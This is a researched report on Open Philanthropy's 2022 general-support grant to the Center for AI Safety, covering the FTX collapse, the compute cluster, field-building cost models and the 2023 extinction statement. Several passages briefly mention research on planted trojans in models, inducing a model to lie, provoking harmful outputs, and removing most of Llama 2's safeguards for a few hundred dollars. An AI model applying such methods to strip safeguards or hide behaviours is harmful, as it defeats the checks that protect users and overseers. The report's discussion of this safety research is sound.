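# Open Philanthropy's 2022 grant to the Center for AI Safety

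## What Open Philanthropy gave, and why

In November 2022 Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaking organization, recommended a grant of $5,160,000 to the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit then about seven months old. CAIS does AI safety research and field-building, which means bringing more researchers into the field. Six months later, CAIS published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which made headlines around the world.

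Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It recommends grants (Berger, 2024) but usually does not pay them itself. The payer is most often Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy recommended more than $650 million in grants in 2022, and the CAIS grant was less than 1 percent of that total.

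The same sum was very large for CAIS, which spent $816,760 in 2022, less than a sixth of the grant, and ended the year with five employees. Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher who finished a doctorate at Berkeley that year, ran the organization as its president. Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety*, a profile built from tax filings, lists Oliver Zhang as co-founder. They formed CAIS in April 2022.

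### What general support means

General support pays for an organization as a whole and lets it decide how to spend the money, while a project grant pays for a named piece of work. General support was long the rarer kind. Paul Brest, who led the Hewlett Foundation, wrote in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*'s *Smart Money* that in 2001 it made up less than 16 percent of the grant budgets of the thousand largest foundations.

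Brest distinguished two versions. In one, donors attach no conditions and follow the grantee's progress through newsletters and annual reports. In the other, funder and grantee first agree on a plan, the outcomes they expect and how the grantee will report, and the grantee then has wide freedom in carrying out the plan. Open Philanthropy's usual practice fell between the two. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky explained in *Projects, People and Processes* (2017) that staff found an outline of planned projects helpful even when a grant was mainly a bet on people. Once the plans looked sensible, they tended to give support "with no strings attached, in case plans change." CAIS probably supplied such an outline, but the public record does not contain one.

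In reply to skeptics, Brest argued that a funder can evaluate general support by adopting the grantee's mission and measuring success as the grantee does. On that view, the $5.16 million grant should be judged by everything CAIS did with its budget, including what failed, rather than by one successful program. A charity may also use general support for a limited amount of lobbying, although US tax rules forbid a foundation to earmark money for that purpose.

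### The writeup and the money trail

The writeup on Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety* page states the grant amount and adds two sentences. One describes CAIS's work as technical research and field-building "aimed at reducing catastrophic and existential risks" from AI. The other places the grant in Open Philanthropy's focus area of potential risks from advanced AI. The page gives no further rationale, no prediction and no budget, and it doesn't mention any program or the compute cluster that CAIS lends to researchers.

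Brief summaries like this one were standard from 2012 to mid-2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*. Open Philanthropy's *Our Process for Publishing Grant Pages* explains that communications staff drafted the text and the grant investigator (the employee who had examined the proposal) approved it. The full argument for a grant went into an internal document. In an essay on its giving philosophy, Open Philanthropy defended this separation by arguing that staff who had to justify every grant in public might avoid good ones that were hard to explain. A fuller case for the CAIS grant therefore very likely exists, but because it is private, outsiders cannot compare what the funder expected with what it got.

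Good Ventures lists the same amount and description on its own site. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, another profile drawn from tax filings, shows two payments from the Good Ventures Foundation under 2023, one of $5,160,000 and one of $4,025,729, for a total of $9,185,729. The smaller payment matches a second general support grant that Open Philanthropy awarded in April 2023. The 2022 grant therefore appears to have been paid in 2023.

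The Good Ventures Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation* covers a tax year that ran from July 1, 2022 to June 30, 2023, so a payment Grantable labels "2023" could have been made in December 2022. CAIS's own tax return, as republished by Intellispect, makes this unlikely. It shows contributions of $6,658,500 for calendar 2022. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX transferred at least $6.5 million to CAIS that year, so the total is too small to include another $5.16 million. The balance sheet also shows no grants receivable. If Grantable's label follows the foundation's tax year, the payment was made between January and June 2023, and CAIS had the cash for at most five months before it published the extinction statement. A gap between award and payment is ordinary. Open Philanthropy says the formal approval stage, in which the paying foundation does its legal checks, takes about a month, or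 three to six months or more for especially complicated grants.

Open Philanthropy made three more grants to CAIS within the following year. Good Ventures dates the philosophy fellowship grant to February 2023 (*Center for AI Safety*) and the second general support grant to April. The last, in October, was an exit grant, a final grant that gives the recipient time to find other funders. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety Exit Grant October 2023* describes it as roughly a year of operating support.

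| Award date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | $5,160,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | $1,433,000 | Philosophy fellowship, a workshop on adversarial robustness, and prizes for safety competitions at the 2022 NeurIPS conference |
| April 2023 | $4,025,729 | General support |
| October 2023 | $1,866,559 | Exit grant, as general support |
| **Total** | **$12,485,288** | |

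The November grant is 41 percent of the total. By the time of the February award, the 2022 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, was over, and CAIS had launched the philosophy fellowship before the end of 2022. Open Philanthropy therefore earmarked separate money for work that was already finished or under way, and an estimate of what the November grant bought should not count that work again.

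Open Philanthropy also changed its description of CAIS's work, from research and field-building in the November writeup to "research, field-building, and advocacy" in the April one. If the wording dates from the time of each award, Open Philanthropy knew before the extinction statement appeared that it was also funding public advocacy.

### Likely reasons for choosing CAIS

The writeup gives no reasons for the grant, so readers can only infer them from Open Philanthropy's general principles and what it already knew about Hendrycks.

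Open Philanthropy's principles start with choosing problems that are important, neglected and tractable. Coefficient Giving defines importance as how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, neglectedness as how little philanthropic money it already attracts, and tractability as how much such funding can contribute to further progress. AI risk had met this standard years before the grant. Berger recalled that other grantmakers almost entirely neglected the subject when Open Philanthropy took it up in 2015. But these criteria are for choosing a field, and they explain much less about why one new organization within it should get $5 million.

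"Hits-based giving" comes a little closer to explaining the grant. This idea, borrowed from venture capital, holds that a few huge successes account for most of what philanthropy achieves, so a funder should accept many failures to catch them. Open Philanthropy illustrated it with two imaginary grants of $1 million each. One is certain to prevent 500 deaths. The other has a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000 and otherwise does nothing. Open Philanthropy would regard them as equally good, because the second also prevents 0.1 × 5,000 = 500 deaths in expectation. It was open to backing work more than 90 percent likely to fail if the possible gain was large enough. A funder with that outlook would not be put off by an organization with five employees and hardly any institutional record. But hits-based giving would justify nearly any long shot, so it explains why Open Philanthropy could fund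 CAIS but not why it wanted to.

Hendrycks himself is probably the better explanation for the grant. By 2022 he had a research record that people outside AI safety took seriously. He contributed GELU, a mathematical function that became a default component of large neural networks, including GPT-3. Schmidt Sciences' *Dan Hendrycks* also credits him with the main baseline method for detecting inputs unlike a model's training data. He was the main author of the paper that introduced MMLU, a widely used test of language models' knowledge.

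Open Philanthropy also already knew Hendrycks. It had chosen him for the 2020 class of its AI fellowship, which supports PhD students, as one of 10 from more than 380 applicants. It estimated that the whole class would cost $2.3 million over five years, and said it selected fellows partly for their interest in making AI's long-term effects a central focus of their research. By November 2022 it had known him for more than two years, which fits Karnofsky's view that the only good way to evaluate people is to work with them for an extended period. This relationship is better documented than any other possible reason for the grant, but the documents don't show how much it influenced the decision.

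Hendrycks's approach to the field may also have appealed to Open Philanthropy. In 2022 he and Mantas Mazeika published a framework for analyzing how AI research affects risks to society, which treats safety as a question for AI research in general. CAIS's first-year program took the same approach and sought out machine learning researchers in venues they already used. According to the return on Intellispect, its workshop at NeurIPS drew more than 140 papers, and its contest in detecting trojans (hidden behaviors planted in a model) drew over 1,200 submissions from 70 teams. A funder that wanted more mainstream researchers working on safety had reason to like this. The workshop's turnout is very unlikely to have influenced the award, though, because the conference didn't open until the end of November.

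### FTX and the November pause

FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022, the same month Open Philanthropy awarded the grant. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had quickly become a major funder of work on catastrophic risks. FTX paid CAIS at least $6.5 million between May and September 2022, according to a court motion cited in Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). If CAIS recorded all of this money as contributions, FTX supplied about 98 percent of the donations CAIS received in its first year.

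CAIS's 2022 return shows revenue of $6,660,060, expenses of $816,760, and $5,896,229 in cash at the end of December, enough for more than five years at its 2022 rate of spending. But a bankruptcy estate can try to recover money that the failed company gave away, and a demand for the full $6.5 million would have left CAIS some $600,000 short even if it had handed over all its cash. CAIS also recorded $5,841,740 of its net assets as donor-restricted, which is exactly its contributions minus its expenses, and only $1,560 as unrestricted. The return does not specify what the restrictions were, but general support from a solvent funder was clearly worth more to CAIS that winter than its bank balance would suggest.

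The dates do not establish that Open Philanthropy stepped in to replace the FTX money. On November 10, the day before the bankruptcy filing, Karnofsky (2022) announced in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* that Open Philanthropy was pausing most new commitments in its "longtermist" programs, which concern humanity's long-run future and include AI risk. FTX's troubles meant that more good projects would be competing for less money, and Open Philanthropy's own resources had shrunk, partly because Meta stock had fallen. The funder would still honor existing commitments, prevent damaging disruption to the work of core grantees, and make some time-sensitive grants, especially small ones, that seemed very likely to clear a higher bar.

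The CAIS grant is dated only by month, so Open Philanthropy could have approved it before the pause or as an exception to it. Earlier approval seems more likely, because the exception favored small sums and this grant was $5.16 million. CAIS also had nearly $6 million in the bank and could pay its bills that month. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Center* listing includes another AI grant from November 2022, $1,250,000 in general support for that safety nonprofit. The CAIS grant may still have been a rescue, since it is close in size to the FTX money CAIS had not yet spent, and Karnofsky had said that Open Philanthropy would consider FTX grantees working in its focus areas.

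If Open Philanthropy approved the grant before the collapse, it chose to give $5.16 million to a young organization that already had several years of funding, presumably so that CAIS could grow much faster. The grant then became a lifeline by accident. If Open Philanthropy approved it after the collapse, it was knowingly protecting CAIS while turning away most new requests, which would imply that it thought highly of the organization.

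Later events suggest that the opinion was high in either case. In a January 30, 2023 post, *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, Karnofsky reported that the pause had ended about a month earlier. Staff had ranked nearly all the longtermist grants of the previous 18 months and set a new threshold. He estimated that only about 55 percent of that spending would have met it. CAIS received its second general support grant under this stricter standard less than three months later.

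On October 25, 2023, FTX's bankruptcy estate asked a Delaware court for a subpoena to make CAIS disclose the payments it had received from FTX and any related contracts, Bloomberg Law reported. It is unclear how that request was resolved or whether CAIS returned any of the money. The estate's general deadline for suing recipients passed in November 2024, two years after FTX filed for bankruptcy. Unless the estate had sued CAIS by then, or CAIS had agreed to extend the deadline, CAIS was probably no longer at risk of losing the money.

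## What the money paid for: computing power and field-building

CAIS spent $8,134,449 in 2023, about ten times as much as the year before, according to its Form 990, the public tax return that US nonprofits file each year. Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc* reproduces the return's program descriptions, which list $1.2 million for field-building and $2.8 million for the compute cluster, a shared set of processors. The other $4.1 million presumably went to CAIS's own research, advocacy and running costs.

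Nobody outside CAIS can tell which of those dollars came from the November 2022 grant. General support is pooled with other income, and spending it on computing frees other money for expenses such as rent. CAIS began 2023 with nearly $5.9 million in cash, most or all of it from FTX, and Open Philanthropy awarded it another $5.46 million in February and April. Grantable also lists $2.5 million from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation across 2023 and 2024.

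On paper, CAIS could have run the same programs in 2023 without the grant, since its cash in the bank and the two later awards add up to about $11.4 million. But a careful charity would hesitate to spend the FTX cash, which the bankruptcy estate might reclaim. Without that cash, the February and April awards fall $2.7 million short of the year's expenses. The November grant more than covers that gap, though other donors might have filled it, or Open Philanthropy might have given more in April.

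### The compute cluster

Many safety experiments require running or retraining large language models, which takes graphics processing units (GPUs), the specialized chips that do most AI computing. Companies have thousands of GPUs, but most university labs have few. Steven Basart, who managed research and development at CAIS, argued that researchers should share one facility because it spreads a cost that would otherwise run to millions for each of them. He made this argument in *Accelerating AI Safety Research at Lower Cost in the Cloud* (2024), a case study by WEKA, the company that supplies the cluster's storage software.

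CAIS launched the cluster in February 2023 and made it free to use. It offered 256 Nvidia A100 GPUs, each with 80 gigabytes of memory, and staff to help users. CAIS rents the machines from Oracle's cloud service. Researchers log in remotely and submit jobs to a scheduler, which assigns each one to GPUs as they become free. Some users run many small simulations, each on a single GPU, while others study large language models.

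The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) let anyone apply to use its compute cluster, but warned in the application form, *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, that limited capacity made the offer "primarily for professors." It later closed the form. Under the current user guide, *Getting Started*, the head of a research group has to contact the cluster's administrators to get access. The collaborators CAIS names are professors at Berkeley, Stanford, Cambridge and 11 other universities.

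By November 2023, the cluster's roughly 200 users were working on 63 projects and had produced 32 papers, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #28* (2023), a newsletter reviewing the year. The tax return gives 36 papers for the full year, including some still under review. Usage was much lower at first. When CAIS began looking for a new storage system, about 30 researchers were using the cluster at any given time, and slow storage was already delaying them. One user unexpectedly generated 50 terabytes of data. WEKA, the storage vendor, credits its own product with much of the later growth, a claim that serves its interests, but the earlier delays show that CAIS had to provide adequate storage as well as rent GPUs.

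In a CAIS survey of the cluster's users, 70 percent of the labs that responded said their project would have been impossible in its current scope without the cluster, and the other 30 percent said it significantly sped up their work. This is weak evidence of what the cluster added. CAIS did not give the number of responses in the newsletter or the tax return, and in the return it attributed the same percentages to researchers instead of labs. People who get free computing have a reason to praise it, and those who got little out of it are less likely to answer. Projects that were impossible "in their current scope" might also have been possible at a smaller scale. Following up with applicants whom CAIS turned away, to see how many did the research anyway, would provide better evidence.

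The papers themselves are better evidence, and some were prominent. *DecodingTrust* tested OpenAI's GPT models for toxicity, stereotypes, privacy, fairness and several other properties, and won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS 2023. *Representation Engineering* showed that researchers could make a language model lie or be honest by manipulating its internal workings. Hendrycks co-authored both, so the cluster served CAIS's own research as well as outsiders' research. He was not a co-author of *The Reversal Curse*, by Lukas Berglund, Owain Evans and colleagues, which found that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" does not automatically learn that B is A.

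Other papers on the Center for AI Safety's list make the count less impressive. One uses machine learning to detect Android malware, and another introduces a dataset of vulnerable source code. Both are useful computer security research but are only loosely connected to catastrophic risk from AI. In another project, a team removed most of the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2 model on a budget of a few hundred dollars. The team could probably have paid for the final training run itself, although earlier experiments may have cost more.

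The cluster's output kept growing after the grant period. By the end of 2024 it had supported about 350 researchers and 109 papers, which together had more than 4,000 citations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #45* (2024). The center still lists the cluster's size as 256 GPUs, but new outside users must now hold an AI safety research grant from Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Wendy Schmidt. This rule may mean that Schmidt Sciences helps pay for the cluster, but the center does not name a funder on the cluster's page.

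### What a year of computing cost

By a rough estimate, running the cluster's 256 GPUs around the clock for a year would cost $8.97 million, which is 1.7 times the November grant and more than CAIS's entire spending in 2023. This assumes 2.24 million GPU-hours (256 GPUs for 8,760 hours) at $4.00 each, the price Oracle advertised shortly before 2023 for the 80-gigabyte A100 on machines with the same network speed that CAIS described. Counting only from February, the cost would still be about $8.2 million.

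CAIS therefore cannot have paid the list price for 256 GPUs all year. Its reported $2.8 million works out to about $1.36 per GPU-hour over 11 months, a third of the advertised rate, and probably had to cover support staff too. CAIS may have received a large discount, since cloud companies often give them to customers who commit to long rentals. It may also have rented fewer machines than it advertised. WEKA describes its first installation as covering ten nodes, and Oracle's machines hold eight GPUs each, for a total of 80 GPUs. At list price, 80 GPUs for a full year cost $2.8 million, the same as the reported figure. That could easily be a coincidence, because CAIS reported 256 GPUs in its tax return. A discount seems likelier, but it is hard to be sure without the rental contract.

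The reported figure is the better one for judging the grant. The cluster cost $2.8 million, which is about 54 percent of the grant, or roughly $44,000 for each of the 63 projects. The grant could cover the cluster and all the reported field-building, with more than $1 million left over.

It is unclear whether the grant paid for the cluster. CAIS did not name a funder for the cluster in its application form or its 2023 review. The cluster opened in February 2023, and the grant money probably arrived between January and June, so CAIS may have paid the first bills from cash it already had. The record shows at most that the grant helped CAIS afford the cluster.

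Open Philanthropy had been much more specific about a computing grant it made eight months before the CAIS award. In March 2022 it recommended $1,443,540 over three years to Hofvarpnir Studios. Good Ventures' *Hofvarpnir Studios — Compute Cluster for AI Safety Research* (2022) gives the purpose as creating and maintaining a compute cluster. Open Philanthropy named the users as the lab of Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor, and researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence. An outsider can check whether the cluster exists and whether those researchers use it.

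The Hofvarpnir grant averages about $481,000 a year, while CAIS spent nearly six times that on its cluster in 2023 and opened it to many universities. Open Philanthropy funded computing again in 2025, when it recommended $2,587,634 to help Steinhardt's lab buy more (Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research* (2025)). Since it was willing to earmark money for computing, the lack of any such purpose in the CAIS writeup suggests that it let CAIS decide whether to spend the money that way. CAIS may still have included a cluster in the plans it presented.

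### Philosophers, students and contests

CAIS's field-building programs cost less than half as much as the cluster and reached more people. The most unusual was the philosophy fellowship, which brought a dozen academic philosophers together for seven months in 2023. They wrote 21 papers on questions such as whether AI systems would seek power and whether they could have moral status. They also started three workshops at philosophy conferences, two books and a special issue of a journal, which received more than 30 submissions. This was a lot of activity from a small group in a field that had few philosophers, though the number of papers is not a good measure of their influence.

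CAIS also taught an online course on the technical side of machine learning safety, wrote a textbook and held a three-day workshop for legal scholars and policy researchers. It reported different attendance figures in its newsletter and its tax return. For the course, the newsletter lists about 100 participants in two online cohorts, while the return lists 291 students. For the workshop, the newsletter lists 20 participants and the return lists 25. The return may include people or sessions that the newsletter left out, so the figures are best read as approximate.

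CAIS tried to interest established researchers at the big machine learning conferences. In 2023 it helped organize informal gatherings on AI safety at NeurIPS and ICML, each of which drew roughly 300 people. The Trojan Detection Challenge grew from 70 teams in 2022 to more than 125 in 2023, when it added a track on provoking language models into harmful behavior.

Much of this work had separate funding. In February 2023, Open Philanthropy awarded $1,433,000 for the philosophy fellowship, a robustness workshop and competition prizes, probably including those for the Trojan Detection Challenge. It did not list the courses, the textbook, the law workshop or the socials, so those are the programs most likely to have benefited from general support. The February award was larger than the $1.2 million that CAIS reported spending on all field-building in 2023. Some of it went to prizes from the previous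 year, but it must still have paid for a good part of the 2023 total. The November grant probably supported the cluster, research and advocacy more than field-building.

### Measuring field-building in research years

CAIS commissioned cost-effectiveness models to help it choose among field-building programs. The models measure benefit in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is a year of full-time work (40 hours a week for 50 weeks) done in the present by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The work must be on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to make AI systems withstand inputs designed to fool them.

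For each participant in a program, the models calculate

$$\text{QARYs} = s \times a \times \int_0^{60} h(t)\,r(t)\,p(t)\,d(t)\,q(t)\,dt$$

Here *s* is a weight for the type of researcher and *a* is ability. The terms inside the integral change over a period of up to 60 years: *h* is the amount of research labor, *r* the relevance of the topic, *p* productivity, *d* a discount for later research, and *q* the probability that the person still works in AI. A program's benefit is the total with the program minus the total without it.

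For example, suppose a $100,000 program reaches 100 average scientists who would otherwise work on topics with no relevance to safety. Afterward, each spends a 60-year career on research that is 1 percent as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. If nothing else changes over time, each contributes 60 × 0.01 = 0.6 QARYs. The program produces 60 QARYs for $100,000, or 600 per $1 million.

The full models gave these results for several CAIS programs, with a directly funded scientist for comparison:

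| Program | Cost | QARYs gained | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS safety social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| NeurIPS safety workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| One scientist funded for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |

On these numbers, all three conference programs outperform paying a scientist directly, the social by a factor of about 170. The comparison does not obviously favor the programs, since the modelers assumed that the funded scientist was ten times as able as the average researcher and would otherwise have done nothing relevant to safety. CAIS also published the result for its own summer course, which scored far below the scientist and which CAIS discontinued, so it was not seeking only flattering numbers.

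The inputs are much less certain than they look in the table. They came from surveys of practitioners and the judgment of CAIS staff, and Hendrycks gave the modelers some early guidance. Relevance is the clearest example. The modelers rated research on trojans as ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, and research on making AI systems averse to power as a hundred times as relevant. They also counted a professor as equal to ten research scientists and a PhD student as a tenth of a research scientist. These weights reflect CAIS's opinions about which research matters, and someone with different opinions could get a very different ranking.

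Most of the benefit also depends on tiny changes in what people study. For the Trojan Detection Challenge, the modelers assumed that 2 percent of the later research by participating scientists, professors and PhD students would move toward trojans, which raises the average relevance of their work from 5.05 to 5.15. This guess is plausible but almost impossible to check, because researchers often change topics for other reasons. If the real shift were 1 percent, the challenge would lose close to half its benefit and score about the same as the funded scientist.

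The workshop and the social have more room for error, but they rest on the same kind of assumption. The social cost about $15 per participant, which implies some 350 people, so the model's estimate comes to more than 0.4 QARYs per person, or about five months of an average scientist's research. This is possible if a few professors changed direction because of a conversation there, but very unlikely if most of the guests were already interested in safety. The true benefit could be zero, but even a hundredth of the estimate would make the social a reasonable use of $5,200.

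The scores also can't be applied to the $5.16 million grant. A funder can't pay for a thousand socials, because there are only a few major conferences a year and a limited number of researchers to invite. The 2022 workshop and challenge probably took place before the grant money arrived. The published results do not cover the compute cluster, which was CAIS's largest program in 2023. QARYs don't count the work of politicians or lobbyists, so the models can't be used to value advocacy.

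## The 2023 extinction statement and the grant's share in it

CAIS is best known for a 22-word statement it published on May 30, 2023. The statement calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but it recommends no policy.

### How the statement came about

David Krueger, a machine learning researcher then at Cambridge, initiated the statement, as he later told a Canadian parliamentary committee. He said that for most of his time in the field, the subject had been taboo and researchers had feared for their careers if they raised it. He also proposed keeping the text to one sentence, so that more people could agree with it. CAIS hosted the statement and checked the signatures.

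In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with AI, had published a longer letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the largest models. More than 1,000 people signed, but few of them worked at the leading AI companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that the letter lacked technical nuance about where to pause, according to *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (Meyer, 2023). *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that Hendrycks wanted a text that experts could sign even if they disagreed about specific dangers or remedies. He thought a long list of proposed interventions would dilute the message.

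The organizers first showed the sentence to a few prominent researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak more freely about AI's dangers. It then reached several major AI companies, where some employees signed. This order probably helped, since it is easier to sign something that Hinton has already signed. CAIS confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

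According to the preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, one aim was to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. For a view to be common knowledge, the people who hold it must also know that the others hold it. Hendrycks told Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their worries only in private.

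More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed by the day of publication, including the heads of three leading AI companies: Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, also signed, as did AI professors from Chinese universities. Some signatories worked well outside the field, such as the former Estonian president Kersti Kaljulaid and the environmentalist Bill McKibben. McKibben told Meyer that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped it would deal with one of these challenges in time.

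Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and led AI research at Meta, did not sign the statement. CAIS pointed out in its press release that none of Meta's leaders had signed. A later copy of the list, CAIS's *Statement on AI Risk*, does include one Meta research scientist. Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak, who had signed the pause letter, were not on the list. It is unclear whether CAIS asked all of these people to sign or whether any of them refused.

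### Headlines and policy

The New York Times covered the statement on its front page, and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, responded that his government was "looking very carefully at this." When reporters asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about the statement, she called AI one of the most powerful technologies of the time and said that its risks had to be mitigated before its opportunities could be seized. That September, the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, quoted the full statement in her State of the Union address.

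The Center for AI Safety cited these responses in its review of 2023 as evidence that the statement had "significantly affected the thinking of top leaders" in the US and UK. It also claimed that the statement had brought extinction risk within the Overton window, the range of ideas that people can discuss publicly without seeming extreme. The second claim has better support. *Facing AI extinction* (Krueger, 2023) describes how a reporter asked Jean-Pierre that spring whether it was "crazy" to worry that AI would kill everyone on Earth, and she could not suppress her laughter. Within weeks of the article, she was answering a similar question seriously. The change in tone is striking, though this is only one anecdote and the first question was much blunter.

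None of these responses committed a government to do anything. The nearest thing to a policy result is the global AI summit that Sunak announced in June and hosted at Bletchley Park in November. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) describes policymakers as in a "state of panic" when he announced it, and mentions the statement as part of the background. But Sunak had already discussed "existential threats" with the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic by May 24, six days before the statement came out (Panickssery, Castiglione and Nardo, *Rishi Sunak mentions "existential threats" in talk with OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic CEOs*, 2023). The same three executives had also met President Biden that month.

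CAIS also advised the British government on the summit's scientific program, so it may have influenced the event more through that work than through the statement. The statement probably made it easier for politicians to talk about extinction, but there is little evidence that it caused any particular policy.

### Open Philanthropy's claim of credit

In March 2024, Berger listed the statement among important developments of 2023 in which Open Philanthropy's funding had played "a (sometimes modest) role." The qualifier applies to the whole list, which also includes a malaria vaccine and a Supreme Court ruling on farm animal welfare, so it doesn't show how large a role he thought the funding played in the statement.

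Berger called CAIS "one of our AI grantees" and credited Open Philanthropy's early commitment to the field for greater awareness of AI risk, but he did not mention the November grant. His broader claim is easier to defend than one about a single grant. Open Philanthropy had supported Hendrycks since he was a doctoral student, and the signatories included Jacob Steinhardt, whose lab used a compute cluster Open Philanthropy had funded. But Hinton and Bengio were famous long before Open Philanthropy took an interest in AI, and their names attracted much more attention.

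Open Philanthropy added the word "advocacy" to its description of CAIS for the April 2023 grant, and may have done so because it knew CAIS was planning a public campaign. It is at least as likely that Open Philanthropy took the wording from CAIS, which described its own work as "research, field-building, and advocacy" in the May 30 press release. Open Philanthropy may also have written the April description after the statement appeared.

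### Would CAIS have published it without the grant?

CAIS could have stayed open until May 30 without the November grant. It spent an average of about $678,000 a month in 2023, and at that rate the cash it had in January would have lasted until late September, even with no new income.

But if CAIS had refused to spend the FTX money, which made up most or all of that cash, the earmarked February award would not have helped much, and the April award came late. CAIS would have had to borrow, find another donor or shrink. Shrinking was possible, since CAIS had spent only about $91,000 a month in 2022, and five months at that level would have cost around $450,000. The grant was therefore valuable mainly as insurance, and because it let CAIS grow without waiting to see what happened to the FTX money.

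The statement almost certainly cost little to produce. The press release does not give a cost, but the work consisted of writing to people, checking their replies, putting up a web page and talking to reporters. If this had occupied the entire organization for two months at its 2022 rate of spending, it would have cost about $180,000, or 3.5 percent of the grant. The real figure could be higher if CAIS hired a publicity firm, or far lower if a few people did the work alongside their other jobs.

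Money was probably less important than finding someone both academics and company executives trusted. Hendrycks had a strong research record and no company of his own to promote. The Future of Life Institute had more experience with open letters, but it had asked AI companies to stop training their largest models, so their chief executives might not have wanted to sign anything else it published. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* reports that the institute returned to a very short text in October 2025, but that text demanded a ban on developing superintelligence, so it doesn't show whether the same executives would have signed a sentence from the institute that asked nothing of them.

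Krueger could also have taken his idea to a university or published it himself. Many of the signatories were ready to speak. Hinton had left Google, and Altman had warned the Senate about advanced AI two weeks before the statement came out. If CAIS had not organized the statement, someone else might well have published something similar in 2023, although perhaps later and with fewer company leaders.

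A rough calculation can combine these considerations. Suppose that without the grant there was a 10 percent chance that CAIS would have been too short of money, or too busy raising it, to publish the statement, and that in that case there was a 50 percent chance that another group would have produced an equally good one. The grant then raised the chance of such a statement by 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. Both inputs are guesses. Someone who thinks CAIS would have frozen the FTX money and laid off staff might put the first at 40 percent, which raises the answer to 20 points. A much higher answer is hard to justify without assuming that CAIS had no other way to survive the winter.

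Even a small share of a large effect can justify $5.16 million, and the grant also paid for much else. But crediting the grant with the whole statement overstates the grant's effect, probably by a factor of five or more.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics thought the statement would do harm by distracting from problems AI was already causing. The linguist Emily Bender wrote the day it appeared that people should worry about what corporations were doing in the name of AI, not about Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* reported that other critics pointed to biased algorithms, exploited labor and stolen data. Hendrycks answered in the press release that governments and industry had to deal with immediate risks such as misinformation while also confronting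 the threat to human existence.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the objection in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated, among other things, how likely various outcomes of AI were and how much they would matter.

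The existential headlines made people more worried about existential risk, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall, and in the first experiment ratings of AI's capability to cause such harms rose by 0.18 points. People in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

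In the second experiment, however, readers of the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the many hypotheses tested, the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051, against a threshold of 0.05). The larger third experiment found no such drop, so the result was probably due to chance.

This is good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes ordinary people stop caring about bias or job losses. It is much weaker evidence about legislatures and funders, which have limited time and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the experiments leave open how institutions set their agendas and spend their money. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, feared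 that Congress would give AI "one shot" of attention and then move on, and an online survey can't settle whether he was right.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds little support for the distraction argument, but accepts that framings could distract if they are very abstract, deal only with future systems and explicitly play down current harms. The extinction statement is abstract and doesn't mention any harm that AI already causes. But it doesn't play those harms down, and its preamble refers to "a broad spectrum of important and urgent risks."

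### Company interests and the funder's influence

Critics also suspected the executives' motives. Meyer argued that the statement suited them because it exaggerated the power of their products and avoided any concrete step that might limit their choices. It is hard to deny that the statement avoided concrete steps, since Hendrycks had left out policy so that more people would sign. The executives' signatures are therefore weak evidence that they would accept rules that limit them. But self-interest poorly explains why the academics signed, especially Hinton, who had given up his job at Google.

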